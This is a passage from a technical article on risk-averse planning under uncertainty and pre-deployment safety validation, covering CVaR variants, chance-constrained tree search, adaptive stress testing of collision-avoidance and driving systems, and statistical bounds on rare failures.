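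The other remedy, called nested or iterated CVaR, is to apply CVaR afresh at every step, working backwards from the last choice. In the example, it values the gamble at −2 from the beginning, so the agent plans the safe option and keeps to it. However, the caution compounds across steps. If a loss of 5 requires three events in a row, each with probability 10%, its probability is 1 in 1,000. Iterated CVaR at 10% counts only the bad branch at each step, so it values the plan as a certain loss of 5. The agent would accept a sure loss of 4 to avoid it, as it does in a similar example from Gagne and Dayan.

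Iterated CVaR also depends on the order in which uncertainty is resolved. *RA-PbRL* (2024) gives two policies with the same distribution of total reward, and therefore the same ordinary CVaR (0.41), but different iterated CVaRs (0.33 and 0.36). *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes this kind of measure as harder to interpret and potentially much more conservative.

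No version of CVaR avoids the dilemma. Shapiro and Li cite a theorem showing that, of the coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes, only the average and the worst case can be split into step-by-step measures of the same kind without changing the total. (Coherent measures satisfy four conditions, one of which is that spreading bets never adds risk.) Consistency alone is still a weak recommendation, because Shapiro and Li also show that for any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, one can construct later risk measures under which the agent would stick to it.

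### Three places to apply CVaR

Three 2026 papers by Yaacov Pariente and Vadim Indelman apply CVaR to different quantities in online POMDP planning. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* applies it once, to the whole return. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* applies it at every step to the value of the next belief. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* applies it to the cost of the current step, over the states the agent might be in, and then averages over the future as usual.

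The first two methods average each step's cost over the belief before they apply CVaR. They therefore respond to risks that observations will reveal, whereas the third responds to risks that stay hidden. In the fast and slow problem, suppose the agent cannot undo the choice of fast but may learn about the fault before the loss of 100,000 arrives. In the two-stage case below, a yellow light comes on in 1% of runs, and in a tenth of those it later turns red, which means the fault is present. The table gives the value of fast at the worst 1%, with costs as negative rewards.

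| When the agent learns of the fault | Whole return | Iterated | Each immediate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not before the loss | 4.41 | 4.41 | −54 |
| One clear warning at step 50 | −54 | −54 | 4.41 |
| Yellow light, then red | −54 | −587 | 4.41 |

Slow is worth 0 throughout, so the measures lead to different choices in every row. Without a warning, the belief at step 100 still gives the fault a probability of 1 in 1,000. The average cost over that belief is 100 in every run, so the first two methods have no variation to account for. With a clear warning, the agent knows its state by step 100, so the immediate cost is certain and the third method reduces to an ordinary expected value. With the two-stage warning, iterated CVaR gives fast the same value as if the fault were certain. CVaR computed from the actual rewards of each run would be −54 in all three cases. If the simulations stopped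 at step 90, every entry would be 5.

In their paper on immediate costs, Pariente and Indelman acknowledge that CVaR at each step can understate the risk over a whole run when costs at different steps are strongly correlated, which is the weakness in the last column.

### Algorithms and guarantees

The iterated method changes the backup in sparse sampling. For each action, the planner samples several next beliefs, estimates their values, and averages only the worst fraction of them. Pariente and Indelman also adapted two tree searches, POMCPOW and the related PFT-DPW, which simulates whole beliefs instead of single states. They dropped rollouts because a CVaR cannot be updated from one new result the way a running average can. Instead, each simulation runs to the maximum depth, and any value beyond that counts as zero. The planner then recalculates CVaR from all the child values. The exploration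 bonus grows as α shrinks, since fewer samples fall in the tail.

The guarantee for this method weakens quickly with the horizon. With H steps left, the error bound contains the factor

H + (H − 1)/α + (H − 2)/α² + … + 1/α^(H−1)

because each level can magnify the errors below it by 1/α. With H = 10, the factor is 55 for ordinary averages and about 1.2 billion for α = 10%. Without discounting, a guaranteed error no larger than the range of a single step's cost would take about 2 million samples per action at each node in the first case and more than 10^22 in the second.

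With CVaR of the immediate cost, the corresponding factor is 55 at any α. The planner calculates this CVaR exactly from its particles, so sampling the future adds only the usual error. The difficulty is instead in representing the dangerous part of the belief with particles. The error from this representation grows with 1/α, but this factor applies once instead of at every level. The number of particles the theory requires grows roughly with 1/α². The method also works with any existing planner and changes only the cost calculation.

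For the whole return, Pariente and Indelman evaluate given policies and speed up the work with a cheaper model of the agent's sensors. Let ε be the largest difference between the cumulative probabilities of the total cost under the cheap and the true model. If ε is below α, the true CVaR of the cost is at most

(1 − ε/α) · CVaR_(α−ε)(cheap model) + (ε/α) · largest possible cost

The formula assumes that any probability the simplified model misplaces belongs at the worst outcome. A planner can discard an action if its lowest possible cost is above another action's highest. But the bound on ε adds up the sensor differences over all steps, and once the total reaches α, the upper limit is the largest cost. If α is 1% and the plan has 100 steps, the sensor models must differ by less than 0.0001 per step on average for the upper limit to stay below the largest cost.

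### Experiments with the three methods

In the tests of whole-return CVaR, the estimated ε was between 0.20 and 0.53. When ε was too large for the formula, the method used the smallest and largest sampled costs instead. These values still separated a safe path from a dangerous one in all three tasks, about 8 to 21 times faster than with the full sensor model. But the theoretical support is weak. For the dangerous path in Laser Tag, a pursuit task, ε was 0.52, at which the theorem guarantees an upper bound with a probability of only about 46%.

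These tests also show the effect of the cutoff. In Laser Tag, the two paths had similar bounds up to a horizon of 4 steps, and then the bounds for the dangerous path rose sharply as it entered the hazard. In an object-pushing task, the bounds diverged at about 6 steps. Lowering α from 50% to 10% did not make the difference appear earlier.

Pariente and Indelman tested the iterated planners on two tasks with α = 10%, 4 seconds of planning per step and 200 episodes per planner. Iterated CVaR of the cost fell by 17% and 35% on the two tasks for POMCPOW, and by 37% and 51% for PFT-DPW. The score was computed over only 3 steps with 5 samples at each step, so the "worst 10%" was the single worst of the five samples.

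The paper on immediate costs compares all the planners on four tasks, with 500 episodes each and α = 10%. The next table shows the POMCPOW versions. Each cell gives the average return, followed by the average return over the worst 10% of episodes.

| Task | Ordinary | Iterated CVaR | CVaR of immediate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Dark (navigation) | −104.1; −451.9 | −21.1; −76.6 | −23.3; −86.2 |
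| Push | −12.2; −44.9 | −12.5; −33.1 | −13.9; −22.4 |
| Laser Tag | −1.0; −83.2 | −5.5; −11.4 | −4.3; −11.5 |
| Pac-Man | −9.6; −67.6 | −6.3; −41.6 | −14.5; −45.5 |

Both risk-averse versions improve the worst episodes on every task. Pariente and Indelman write that their new method has the best whole-run CVaR on all four tasks, but in their results the iterated version leads on three, by a negligible margin in Laser Tag. In Light-Dark, the ordinary version has a lower average than the others. This could not happen if it maximized the average perfectly, so much of the gain there must come from its weak search. Pariente and Indelman also tuned every planner's settings to lower the CVaR of immediate costs, which may have put the ordinary planners at a disadvantage.

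In Push, the object has to pass near an obstacle. Planners using CVaR of the immediate cost had about 40% fewer collisions than the ordinary ones, but they reached the goal in only 27–33% of episodes, compared with 59–71% for the other planners.

None of these experiments involves an event as rare as the fault. The random penalties had probabilities of 10% or 20%, and 200 particles would miss a 1-in-1,000 state 82% of the time.

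### A tree search with a failure limit

A limit on the failure probability of a whole run links decisions that would otherwise be separate. If the limit is 1% and the agent's first action uses up 0.8%, little is left for later actions, so the best first action depends on how risky the rest of the plan is. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) replaced the overall limit with a condition on each history that guarantees the limit is met. Its tree search could then treat the histories separately, and it solved a problem with more than 10^13 states in 3 minutes.

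ConstrainedZero, a planner by Moss and colleagues, uses a neural network to estimate the value of a belief, the promising actions and the probability of a future failure. During training, the program marks every step before a failure in an episode, however early. Like a learned value, the failure estimate at the edge of the search tree can therefore reflect losses beyond the cutoff if the training episodes included such losses.

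The search combines the immediate failure probability p with the later one, p′, as

p + δ(1 − p)p′

where δ is an optional discount. With δ = 1, this is the probability of failing now or later, if the two are independent. With δ = 0.95, a 1-in-1,000 failure 100 steps away would count as about 6 in a million, which brings back the problem that the constraint was supposed to avoid.

The planner averages these estimates up the tree and chooses among the actions whose estimates are below a threshold. During the search, the threshold rises when an action's estimate exceeds it and falls otherwise. With a target of 1%, each rise is 99 times as large as each fall. The threshold never goes below the target, and the program always leaves at least one action available. The planner can therefore exceed the target, as Moss and colleagues acknowledge.

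| Version | Light-Dark (target 1%) | Aircraft collision avoidance (target 1%) | Carbon storage (target 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ConstrainedZero | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Fixed threshold | 66% | 3% | 69% |
| No neural network | 1% | 32% | 100% |

These failure rates come from 100 runs, too few to confirm a true rate of 1%. The fixed threshold still did far worse on two tasks, although it looks stricter. According to Moss and colleagues, this is because it cannot respond to the outcomes of its own actions. Without the network, the planner met the Light-Dark target but averaged a return of only 1.86, compared with 13.07 for the full version.

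### The case for plain expected value

Defenders of expected value can reply that the calculation already accounts for a loss if its penalty is set correctly. If 592 is the right discounted penalty for the fault, a 1-in-1,000 chance of it lowers the expected value by 0.59, and refusing a gain of 5 to avoid it is a mistake. If that seems reckless, the penalty or the discount factor must be wrong, and the designer should correct it instead of adding a second penalty for the same harm.

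Repeated choices strengthen this argument. Suppose an operator faces 100,000 separate choices between fast and slow, with independent faults. Always choosing fast gives a total of about 441,000 on average, and the average of the worst 1% of totals is about 425,000. A planner that applies CVaR to each choice separately always chooses slow and ends with 0, which is far more cautious than an operator who cares about the worst 1% of totals would want.

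The calculation assumes that faults occur independently. If one design flaw could cause the same fault in all 100,000 cases at once, the average total would still be about 441,000, but the worst 1% of outcomes would average a loss of about 5.4 million. The calculation also assumes that the operator survives each loss and can continue. If the first fault ends the operation, later gains can't make up for it, although a defender of expected value would say that the loss assigned to the fault should then include those lost gains.

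In practice, designers often don't know how large a penalty to assign to failure. Moss and colleagues argue that a target failure probability is easier to state, and that industries such as aviation already set one. When they compared ConstrainedZero with a planner that subtracts a penalty for failure, they had to try penalties from 10 to 1,000 to trace the second planner's trade-off between safety and reward. ConstrainedZero met its 1% target directly and achieved a better trade-off.

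A limit on failure probability also implies a tradeoff between reward and catastrophic loss, but an inconsistent one. With Δ = 0.0005, the planner would reject the fast action even for an immediate reward of 5 million, while with Δ = 0.001 it would accept the same action for a gain of 5. The designer avoids assigning a value to the loss, but still has to decide whether the risk should fall above or below the limit.

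## Searching a simulator for failures

A risk measure or a limit on failure probability helps only if some of the planner's simulations contain the failure. A planner that must decide within a second can run only a limited number of simulations, but before deployment its designers can spend days searching the same simulator for circumstances in which the finished planner causes a severe loss. They keep the planner fixed during this search.

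### Three tasks

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides this work into three tasks. In the survey, disturbances are outside influences on a system, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or another driver's swerve. The sequence of disturbances determines what happens in a run, and a probability model gives the likelihood of each sequence.

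Falsification means finding any sequence that makes the system fail. One example proves that the failure can happen in the simulator, but the failure may not matter much. For example, almost any car will crash if an oncoming driver swerves into it at the last moment.

Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failing sequence with the highest probability. That sequence is a sensible place for designers to start, but it may account for little of the total risk. Suppose a system can fail in one way with a probability of 1 in a million, and in a million other ways with a probability of 1 in a billion each. The total risk is then about 1 in 1,000, and fixing the most likely failure removes only a thousandth of it.

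Failure probability estimation adds up the probability of all failing sequences, which is the quantity a chance constraint limits. The estimate doesn't show why the system fails, and it is only as accurate as the model of the disturbances.

If a planner always chooses the fast option, falsification and most-likely-failure analysis would both return a run in which the fault occurs. The planner's failure probability would be 1 in 1,000.

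### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most likely failure by treating the search as a planning problem of its own, in which an adversary chooses the disturbances. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe the procedure:

1. The tester fixes the system under test and the starting situation.
2. At each step, the search chooses a disturbance, and the simulator works out how the system responds.
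3. The search receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as a reward. This number is more negative for less likely disturbances.
4. If the run ends in a failure, the search receives a bonus. Otherwise it receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, such as the closest that two aircraft came to each other.
5. The search uses the total to choose disturbances in later runs.

The rewards are undiscounted, and adding logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the most probable one has the highest total reward.

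The bonus and the miss penalty have to be large enough that a run with a failure scores higher than a run in which nothing goes wrong. In the fast and slow problem, choosing the fault gives a reward of log 0.001, or −6.9, while choosing no fault gives −0.001, so the bonus and penalty together must exceed 6.9.

AST works even when the tester can't see inside the simulator. Lee and colleagues tested a system available only as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so their search chose the seed of the random number generator at each step. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search could return to an earlier point by replaying them. They used a version of UCT that also stores the best complete run, because averaging over runs could otherwise hide a single rare failure.

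### Near-collisions between simulated aircraft

The system was a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Lee and colleagues drew 100 two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model based on radar records. The search controlled the random part of the pilots' flying, and each pilot obeyed a first instruction after five seconds. A near-collision occurred if the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

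With 2,000 runs per encounter and at most 50 one-second steps per run, the search found near-collisions in 18 of the 100 encounters. In a separate comparison that gave both methods equal computing time on a laptop, tree search found more near-collisions as the time increased, and direct sampling found none.

The 18% is not an accident rate, because the search looked for chance events that would lead to a near-collision. When other researchers sampled about 6 million encounters directly, a later prototype had near-collisions in about 1.7 per 10,000. In the 82 encounters where the search found no near-collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether one was impossible or the search had missed it.

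In several of the near-collisions, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so the pilot then climbed towards the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received instructions to climb at the same rate and converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about that problem and were working on it. Other cases involved sudden manoeuvres that pilots almost never make, and tuning ACAS X to prevent them would have produced more unnecessary alerts.

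### A commercial truck

Researchers have since applied AST to driving, shipping and language models that act as planners, according to *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026). Most driving tests used simple academic planners, but in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied AST to a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulation, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the disturbances are errors in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

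Direct sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. After 1,000 training runs, AST caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model on the disturbances from the most dangerous runs so that it produces similar ones. It caused nine collisions in 300 runs.

AST was much cheaper, at about 2 cents of computing per collision compared with 52 cents for the diffusion method. But its collisions mostly followed one pattern and were far less probable, with an average log-probability of −2,870 per failing run, compared with −1,491 for the diffusion method. AST had added sensor errors that weren't needed to cause the crash. Although AST is designed to find the most likely failure, an imperfect search can settle on a very unlikely one.

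A collision also doesn't prove that the planner made a mistake. In four of the diffusion method's nine collisions, the truck would have needed to brake harder than it physically could. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

### From failures to a probability

To estimate a failure probability from such a search, the tester can use importance sampling, which gives less weight to failures that the search draws more often than they would occur naturally. A good sampling distribution is hard to find. The cross-entropy method looks for one by running a batch of simulations, picking the 10% that came closest to failure, and shifting the distribution towards their disturbances. It repeats this until all of that 10% are failures. It then draws a large final sample, adds up the weights of the failures, and divides by the total number of simulations in the sample.

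de Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, give an example with five roads of random length. The average lengths are between 0.1 and 0.4, and the question is how often the shortest route is longer than 2. Five rounds of 1,000 samples raised the average length of the first road from 0.25 to 1.69 in the sampling distribution. A final 100,000 samples then gave a probability of 1.34 in 100,000, with a relative error of 3%. Direct sampling needed 100 million samples for the same accuracy.

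In the fast and slow problem, a run either has the fault or doesn't, so the method can't approach it gradually. But if at least one of the first 1,000 runs has the fault, which has a 63% chance, the method can set the fault's sampling probability to 1. Every later run then fails with a weight of 0.001, and the estimate is exactly right. If fast could also fail without the fault, and no such failure appeared in the first batch, the method would never sample one, and the estimate would leave out that kind of failure.

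Multilevel splitting, which can also supply rare samples inside a search tree, needs no formula for the sampling distribution. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 simulated encounters and the closest 100 all come within 300 metres. The chance of coming that close is then about 0.1. The program discards the other 900 runs, copies the remaining 100 until it has 1,000 again, and makes small random changes to the copies' disturbances. It accepts these changes by a rule that keeps the disturbances in their natural proportions and the aircraft within 300 metres. The closest 100 of the new runs set the next, smaller distance. If 270 of 1,000 runs end in a collision after four such rounds, the estimate is

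0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.000027

With one change per copy, this takes about 5,000 simulations. The same number of direct simulations would have an 87% chance of producing no collisions.

These methods can also fail. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested the cross-entropy method and a diffusion model on a simulated car at a crossroads. They first measured the true failure rates by direct sampling, which took three weeks on a computer cluster. In the rarest case, they needed 707 million runs to collect 1,028 collisions. The coverage score in the table measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the variety of real failures a method reproduced.

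| Other car comes from | True failures per million runs | Cross-entropy: failure rate; coverage | Diffusion: failure rate; coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 | 0%; none | 21.3%; 0.80 |
| West | 21.7 | 0.69%; 0.24 | 0.94%; 0.43 |
| East | 92.5 | 1.38%; 0.38 | 1.60%; 0.78 |
| North | 757 | 1.30%; 0.48 | 0.48%; 0.90 |

The cross-entropy method modeled the dangerous disturbances as a single bell-shaped cluster, but in the first case they were widely scattered. Newer versions, such as the one in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), combine several clusters. The last row shows that a method can have a higher failure rate but worse coverage, because it can reach a high rate by repeating one kind of crash.

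*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) points out that the reliability of an importance-sampling estimate is hard to judge when there are few simulations. Splitting becomes inaccurate if each level has too few samples. Engineers interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test driving systems, said they already use similar techniques, but named the large number of variables in a traffic scenario as a key limitation.

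### The horizon of a stress test

Stress tests also have a cutoff. The aircraft search stopped after 50 steps and the crossroads simulation after 24. In a 90-step stress test of a planner that chooses the fast option, every run would end before the loss at step 100 and count as safe. The search would even learn to avoid the fault, because choosing it would lower the log-probability by 6.9 and never bring the bonus.

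A longer test includes later losses but is harder to search. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) simulated a car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing, with no miss distance in the reward. Tree search found collisions when the test had 50 steps of 0.1 seconds, but none when it had 100 steps of 0.05 seconds and the same search budget. Both tests covered five seconds, so the extra difficulty came from the number of choices.

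One remedy is to reward progress towards failure, for example by using the miss distance. When an easier version of the crossing included the miss distance, every method found collisions quickly, though the pedestrian also started in a more dangerous place. This remedy requires a measurable sign of danger, which the hidden fault in "fast" doesn't give until the loss occurs.

Go-Explore, an algorithm developed for difficult video games, instead restarts the search from points it has already reached. It stores these points, picks one that looks promising or that it has rarely tried, replays the disturbances that led to it, and explores from there. It found collisions in the 100-step test where tree search had failed.

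If the tester already has one failure, the search can work backwards from it. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, used crashes from a crude simulator to find crashes in a more detailed one. Their search began 10 steps before the end of the known crash and moved its starting point 4 steps earlier each time it found a failure. If five starting points in a row led to no failure, the program rejected the crash as a flaw of the crude simulator. In three tests, the method needed 6% to 44% as many steps in the detailed simulator as a search from scratch, which took about 45,000. It also needed 25,600 to 112,000 steps in the crude simulator, so it saves time only if those steps run much faster.

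A tester can also start directly from a late or dangerous state. A run that begins at step 90 with the fault already present reaches the loss in 11 steps. The failure matters only if the system can reach that starting state. Lee and colleagues raised this doubt about one of their near-collisions, in which the aircraft began in an unusual position. To calculate the probability of a failure found this way, the tester has to multiply the chance of reaching the starting state by the chance of failing from there.

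For systems that run for a long time, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) suggests discrete-event simulation, which jumps from one important event to the next, such as from one component failure to another. This kind of simulator could go straight from the start of the fault to the loss at step 100, but someone would have to build it, because an ordinary step-by-step simulator can't skip steps.

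### Using the failures in a planner

Failures found before deployment can improve the planner's sampling, for example by giving IS-DESPOT examples of faults too rare to appear in its training runs. Corso and colleagues describe methods that choose disturbances according to how likely each state is to lead to failure. Ideally, the planner draws a disturbance x in state s in proportion to

p(x | s) · v(s′)

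where s′ is the state that follows and v(s′) is the probability of failure from there. Suppose a gust has a probability of 0.01 and leads to a state with a 50% chance of failure, while calm air leads to one with a 0.1% chance. The planner should then simulate the gust 83% of the time and weight the results to correct for this. In practice, v has to be estimated, and the failures from a stress test provide data for that.

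The failures can also improve a learned value estimate at the cutoff, but only if the faulty runs in the training data keep their weights. If half the training runs of fast contained the fault and all runs counted equally, the network would learn a value of about −299,000 at step 90 instead of the correct −599. The planner would then not choose fast even for an immediate reward of 2,900, although any reward above 5.92 justifies it.

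Designers can also turn failures into constraints. A stress test long enough to reach the loss would show that running fast without an exit is dangerous, and they could then forbid plans that end in that state. But a terminal constraint needs a set of states known to be safe, and the test identifies only the unsafe states it finds.

Recent evidence on feeding failures back into training comes mostly from learned driving systems, which researchers retrain on artificial dangerous scenes. The results vary widely between systems. In *CriticalScenes* (2026), retraining cut one planner's collision rate in staged emergencies from 52.7% to 28.2%, but it cut another's only from 66.7% to 65.2%. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) may help explain the difference. Generic dangerous scenes helped only one of its two planners, while scenes aimed at each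 planner's own weaknesses helped both.

Training on a larger share of dangerous scenes does not always make a system drive better. *RiskStage* (2026) compared training sets with different shares of these scenes. All three systems drove best when the share was 25% or 50%, in tests where their actions affected what happened next. Retraining can also change how a system drives in general. In *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), retraining reduced failures by 30% to 37.5% in scenarios the system had not trained on, partly because the system drove more cautiously there.

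All these systems crashed often in the staged tests, so their failures were easy to find again after retraining. When failures are rare, testers need to search again to check whether retraining worked, because the retrained planner may fail in different circumstances. KataGo's developers had this problem when they trained the program against one attack and it remained vulnerable to variants of that attack.

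## Bounding the chance of catastrophe

A stress test that finds no failures doesn't give a failure probability, because testers choose the disturbances to provoke failures instead of drawing them at their natural rates. If testers search a simulator for failures, fix the ones they find, then search again and find none, the planner may be safe or the second search may have missed the remaining failures. Failure-free runs with disturbances drawn at their natural rates do put an upper limit on the probability, but only for the steps they cover.

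### The rule of three

If each run fails with probability p, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still give a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = −3.00

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons whose operations had so far gone without a particular complication. After 300 such operations, the complication could still occur in up to 1% of patients, at 95% confidence. If the true probability were higher than that, 300 operations without the complication would happen less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the formula is 4.6/n.

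In the fast and slow problem, the loss at step 100 reduces the return by 5,920. The expected discounted loss stays below 1 only if the fault's probability is below 1 in 5,920, and showing this takes about 18,000 runs that reach step 100 without a fault. The fault's actual probability is 1 in 1,000, so 18,000 such runs would almost certainly include a fault, and would contain about 18 on average.

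The figure of 18,000 depends on knowing that the loss comes at step 100. If a single loss of a million could come at any step, including the first, discounting might not reduce it at all, and establishing the same limit would take 3 million clean runs.

Clean runs of 90 steps provide no evidence about step 100, however many there are. The earlier simulators A and B both produce a perfect record over 90 steps, but a run of fast in A can lose a million at step 100.

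### Intervals that understate the risk

Some standard formulas for confidence intervals fail badly for rare events. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, reviewed the methods used in statistical model checking, which estimates by simulation how often a system has some property. They call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as the stated confidence, whatever that value is. The textbook interval based on the normal distribution is unsound. When no simulated run fails, it has zero width and puts the failure probability at exactly 0.

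The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact probability of each number of failures, is sound. When there are no failures, its one-sided version gives the rule of three. The popular Okamoto bound is also sound, but it would need more than 50 million runs to establish the limit that takes 18,000 with the rule of three.

Testers also have to fix the number of runs in advance. Budde and colleagues warn that checking the interval after every run, and stopping once it is narrow enough, makes even a sound method unsound. In an extreme case, a tester restarts the count after each failure, repairs nothing, and stops after 3,000 runs in a row without a failure. A system with a 1-in-1,000 fault would pass this test after about 19,000 runs on average, and any system that sometimes succeeds would pass eventually.

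A sound interval for the average return, unlike one for the probability of failure, requires the designer to bound the possible returns. When runs have a fixed length, that bound follows from the largest possible single reward or loss, so the designer again needs Rmax.

### Using the limit in a decision

A 95% limit is cautious, so a planner that treats it as the actual probability can make poor choices. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using such limits in decision calculations may be counterproductive, and recommends a full probability distribution over p based on everything known about the event.

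Like the mixture rule for choosing actions, that approach depends on its starting assumption, or prior. After 1,000 clean runs of fast, a prior that treats every value of p as equally likely gives an average p of about 1 in 1,000. Fast is then worth −0.91, so the planner chooses slow. The Jeffreys prior, another common "noninformative" prior, gives half that probability, which makes fast worth 2.04, and the planner chooses it. With so little evidence about the fault, the planner's choice depends on which prior is used by convention, unless the designer has real information to put in it, such as failure rates of similar machines.

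Comparing actions by their limits can also mislead when one has been tested more than another. If one action has had 100,000 clean runs and another 1,000, their limits are 0.003% and 0.3% only because of the difference in testing. Tree search makes this worse, because it gives more runs to the action that looks better. In a search that never sampled the fault, fast would get most of the runs and therefore the lower limit.

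*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining several conservative limits also gives an even more conservative one. Suppose a loss requires two independent faults, and neither appeared in its own 300 test runs. Multiplying the two 1% limits gives 1 in 10,000. If each fault had a probability of 1%, the chance of a clean record would be 5% for one fault but only 0.25% for both, so the product is much more conservative than either limit.

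### Failure by step 100 and failure at any time

A simulated run of 100 steps shows only whether a failure occurs within those steps, but some safety limits, such as a chance constraint on a task with no last step, cover the whole future.

A machine with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing at each step will eventually fail with probability 1 if it runs forever. Yet a test of 1,000 runs with 1,000 steps each covers only a million steps and has a 99.9% chance of showing no failure, which is the same result a machine that can never fail would produce. Longer tests don't solve this problem, because any finite test will probably miss a failure rate that is low enough, and any constant rate above zero leads to eventual failure.

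Discounting hides the difference between the two machines. If a failure carries a penalty of a million and γ is 0.95, the first machine's expected discounted loss is at most 0.02. A planner that maximizes only discounted returns can ignore a loss that small, but a designer who has promised that the machine will probably never fail still has to account for the risk of failure.

Legay and Delahaye (2010) wrote in *Statistical Model Checking* that no technique existed for checking such unlimited-time properties from a fixed set of recorded runs. Engineers sometimes cap the length of each run and count undecided runs as ones where the event never happens. Arora and Rao (2019) point out in *The Bouquet Algorithm for Model Checking Unbounded Until* that this can make the estimate inaccurate. If the event is a catastrophe, the error understates the risk, as it does when a planner replaces the tail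 with zero.

### Knowing the smallest transition probability

Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015) showed in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* that one extra number can be enough to bound the chance of catastrophe. That number is p_min, a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. They also assume that the system has finitely many states, that the tester can recognize a state when it recurs, and that the system is a Markov chain, meaning that the current state fixes the probabilities of the next one. An MDP becomes a Markov chain once the agent follows a fixed policy that depends only on the state.

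Every run of a finite Markov chain eventually enters a closed set, a group of states that the run keeps revisiting and can never leave. If the run has entered a closed set without a failure state, it will never fail, and the tester can stop it and record it as safe. The problem is to recognize a closed set from the outside. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It runs the simulator and records the states and transitions. If the run reaches a failure state, it stops and counts a failure.
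2. When the run starts to circulate among a group of states with no observed way out, the group becomes a candidate for a closed set.
3. The algorithm then counts visits to each state in the candidate. If the group had an exit, some state in it would lead out with probability at least p_min, so the chance of missing that exit on k visits is at most (1 − p_min)^k.
4. Once every state has had enough visits, the run stops and counts as safe. If the run leaves the group first, the algorithm drops the candidate and waits for another.

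A run may pass through many false candidates, and each is a chance for error. For the i-th candidate, the algorithm therefore requires

k = (i − log₂ δ) / (−log₂(1 − p_min))

visits, which keeps the chance of a mistake at that candidate to δ/2^i. These chances add up to at most δ over the whole run, however many candidates there are.

On average, the measured failure rate is then too low by at most δ and never too high. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the probability of ever failing is about 3/n + δ. Making δ small adds little to k, which grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

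In the fast and slow problem, suppose the simulator's state shows whether the fault exists and how long it has been running. A run with the fault enters a new state at every step, so no candidate forms before the loss at step 100. A fault-free run stays in one state, and with p_min = 0.001 and δ = 10^−6 the algorithm stops it after about 14,500 steps. Fault-free runs are therefore about 145 times as long as a 100-step test, but they support a claim about all later steps.

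If the simulator showed only "running normally" in both cases, every run would seem to stay in one state, and the algorithm would miss a loss at step 20,000. The guarantee wouldn't apply, because the displayed state would no longer determine the probabilities of what follows.

### What the method costs

The running time depends mostly on how quickly runs reach a closed set and how large that set is. Daca and colleagues tested a protocol model with about 1,700 trillion states in 31 seconds, while an exact calculation did not finish within the 15-minute limit. On an artificial chain with only 39 states, the exact calculation took 2 seconds and their method timed out, because runs through that chain are extremely long. In these tests the method only had to decide whether a probability was above or below a threshold, with a margin of 0.01. Testing for a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in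 a million would take far more runs.

Budde and colleagues add that the method has to store the states it has visited, which in the worst case means every state in the model. Ordinary simulation needs to store only the current state.

The assumption about p_min is a strong one for catastrophes. Daca and colleagues consider it light because p_min can often be worked out from a model's written description or from known reaction rates in chemistry. But a designer who sets p_min to 0.001 assumes that no single step can produce an event with a probability below 0.001, which excludes much of what the test was supposed to find. Setting p_min to one in a billion is safer but makes each clean run about a million times longer. A simulator that draws continuous noise may have no smallest probability.

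### Bounds for a system that makes choices

When the policy isn't fixed, the tester has to consider every action in every state. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) extends the p_min method to this case. The algorithm counts how often each action led to each next state and calculates a cautious lower estimate of every transition probability. The estimates for an action in a given state add up to less than 1. The algorithm calculates an upper bound on the chance of reaching a target by assuming that all the missing probability leads there, and a lower bound by assuming that none does.

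Suppose five samples of an action reached the target once and a dead end four times. At an error tolerance of 10%, the lower estimate for the dead end is 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, so the upper bound for the target falls from 1 to 0.68. After 1,000 clean runs of the action fast, the same calculation at a 5% tolerance leaves 3.9% of the probability unaccounted for, which becomes the upper bound for the fault. This bound is 13 times the limit from the rule of three, but it can be passed up through a tree.

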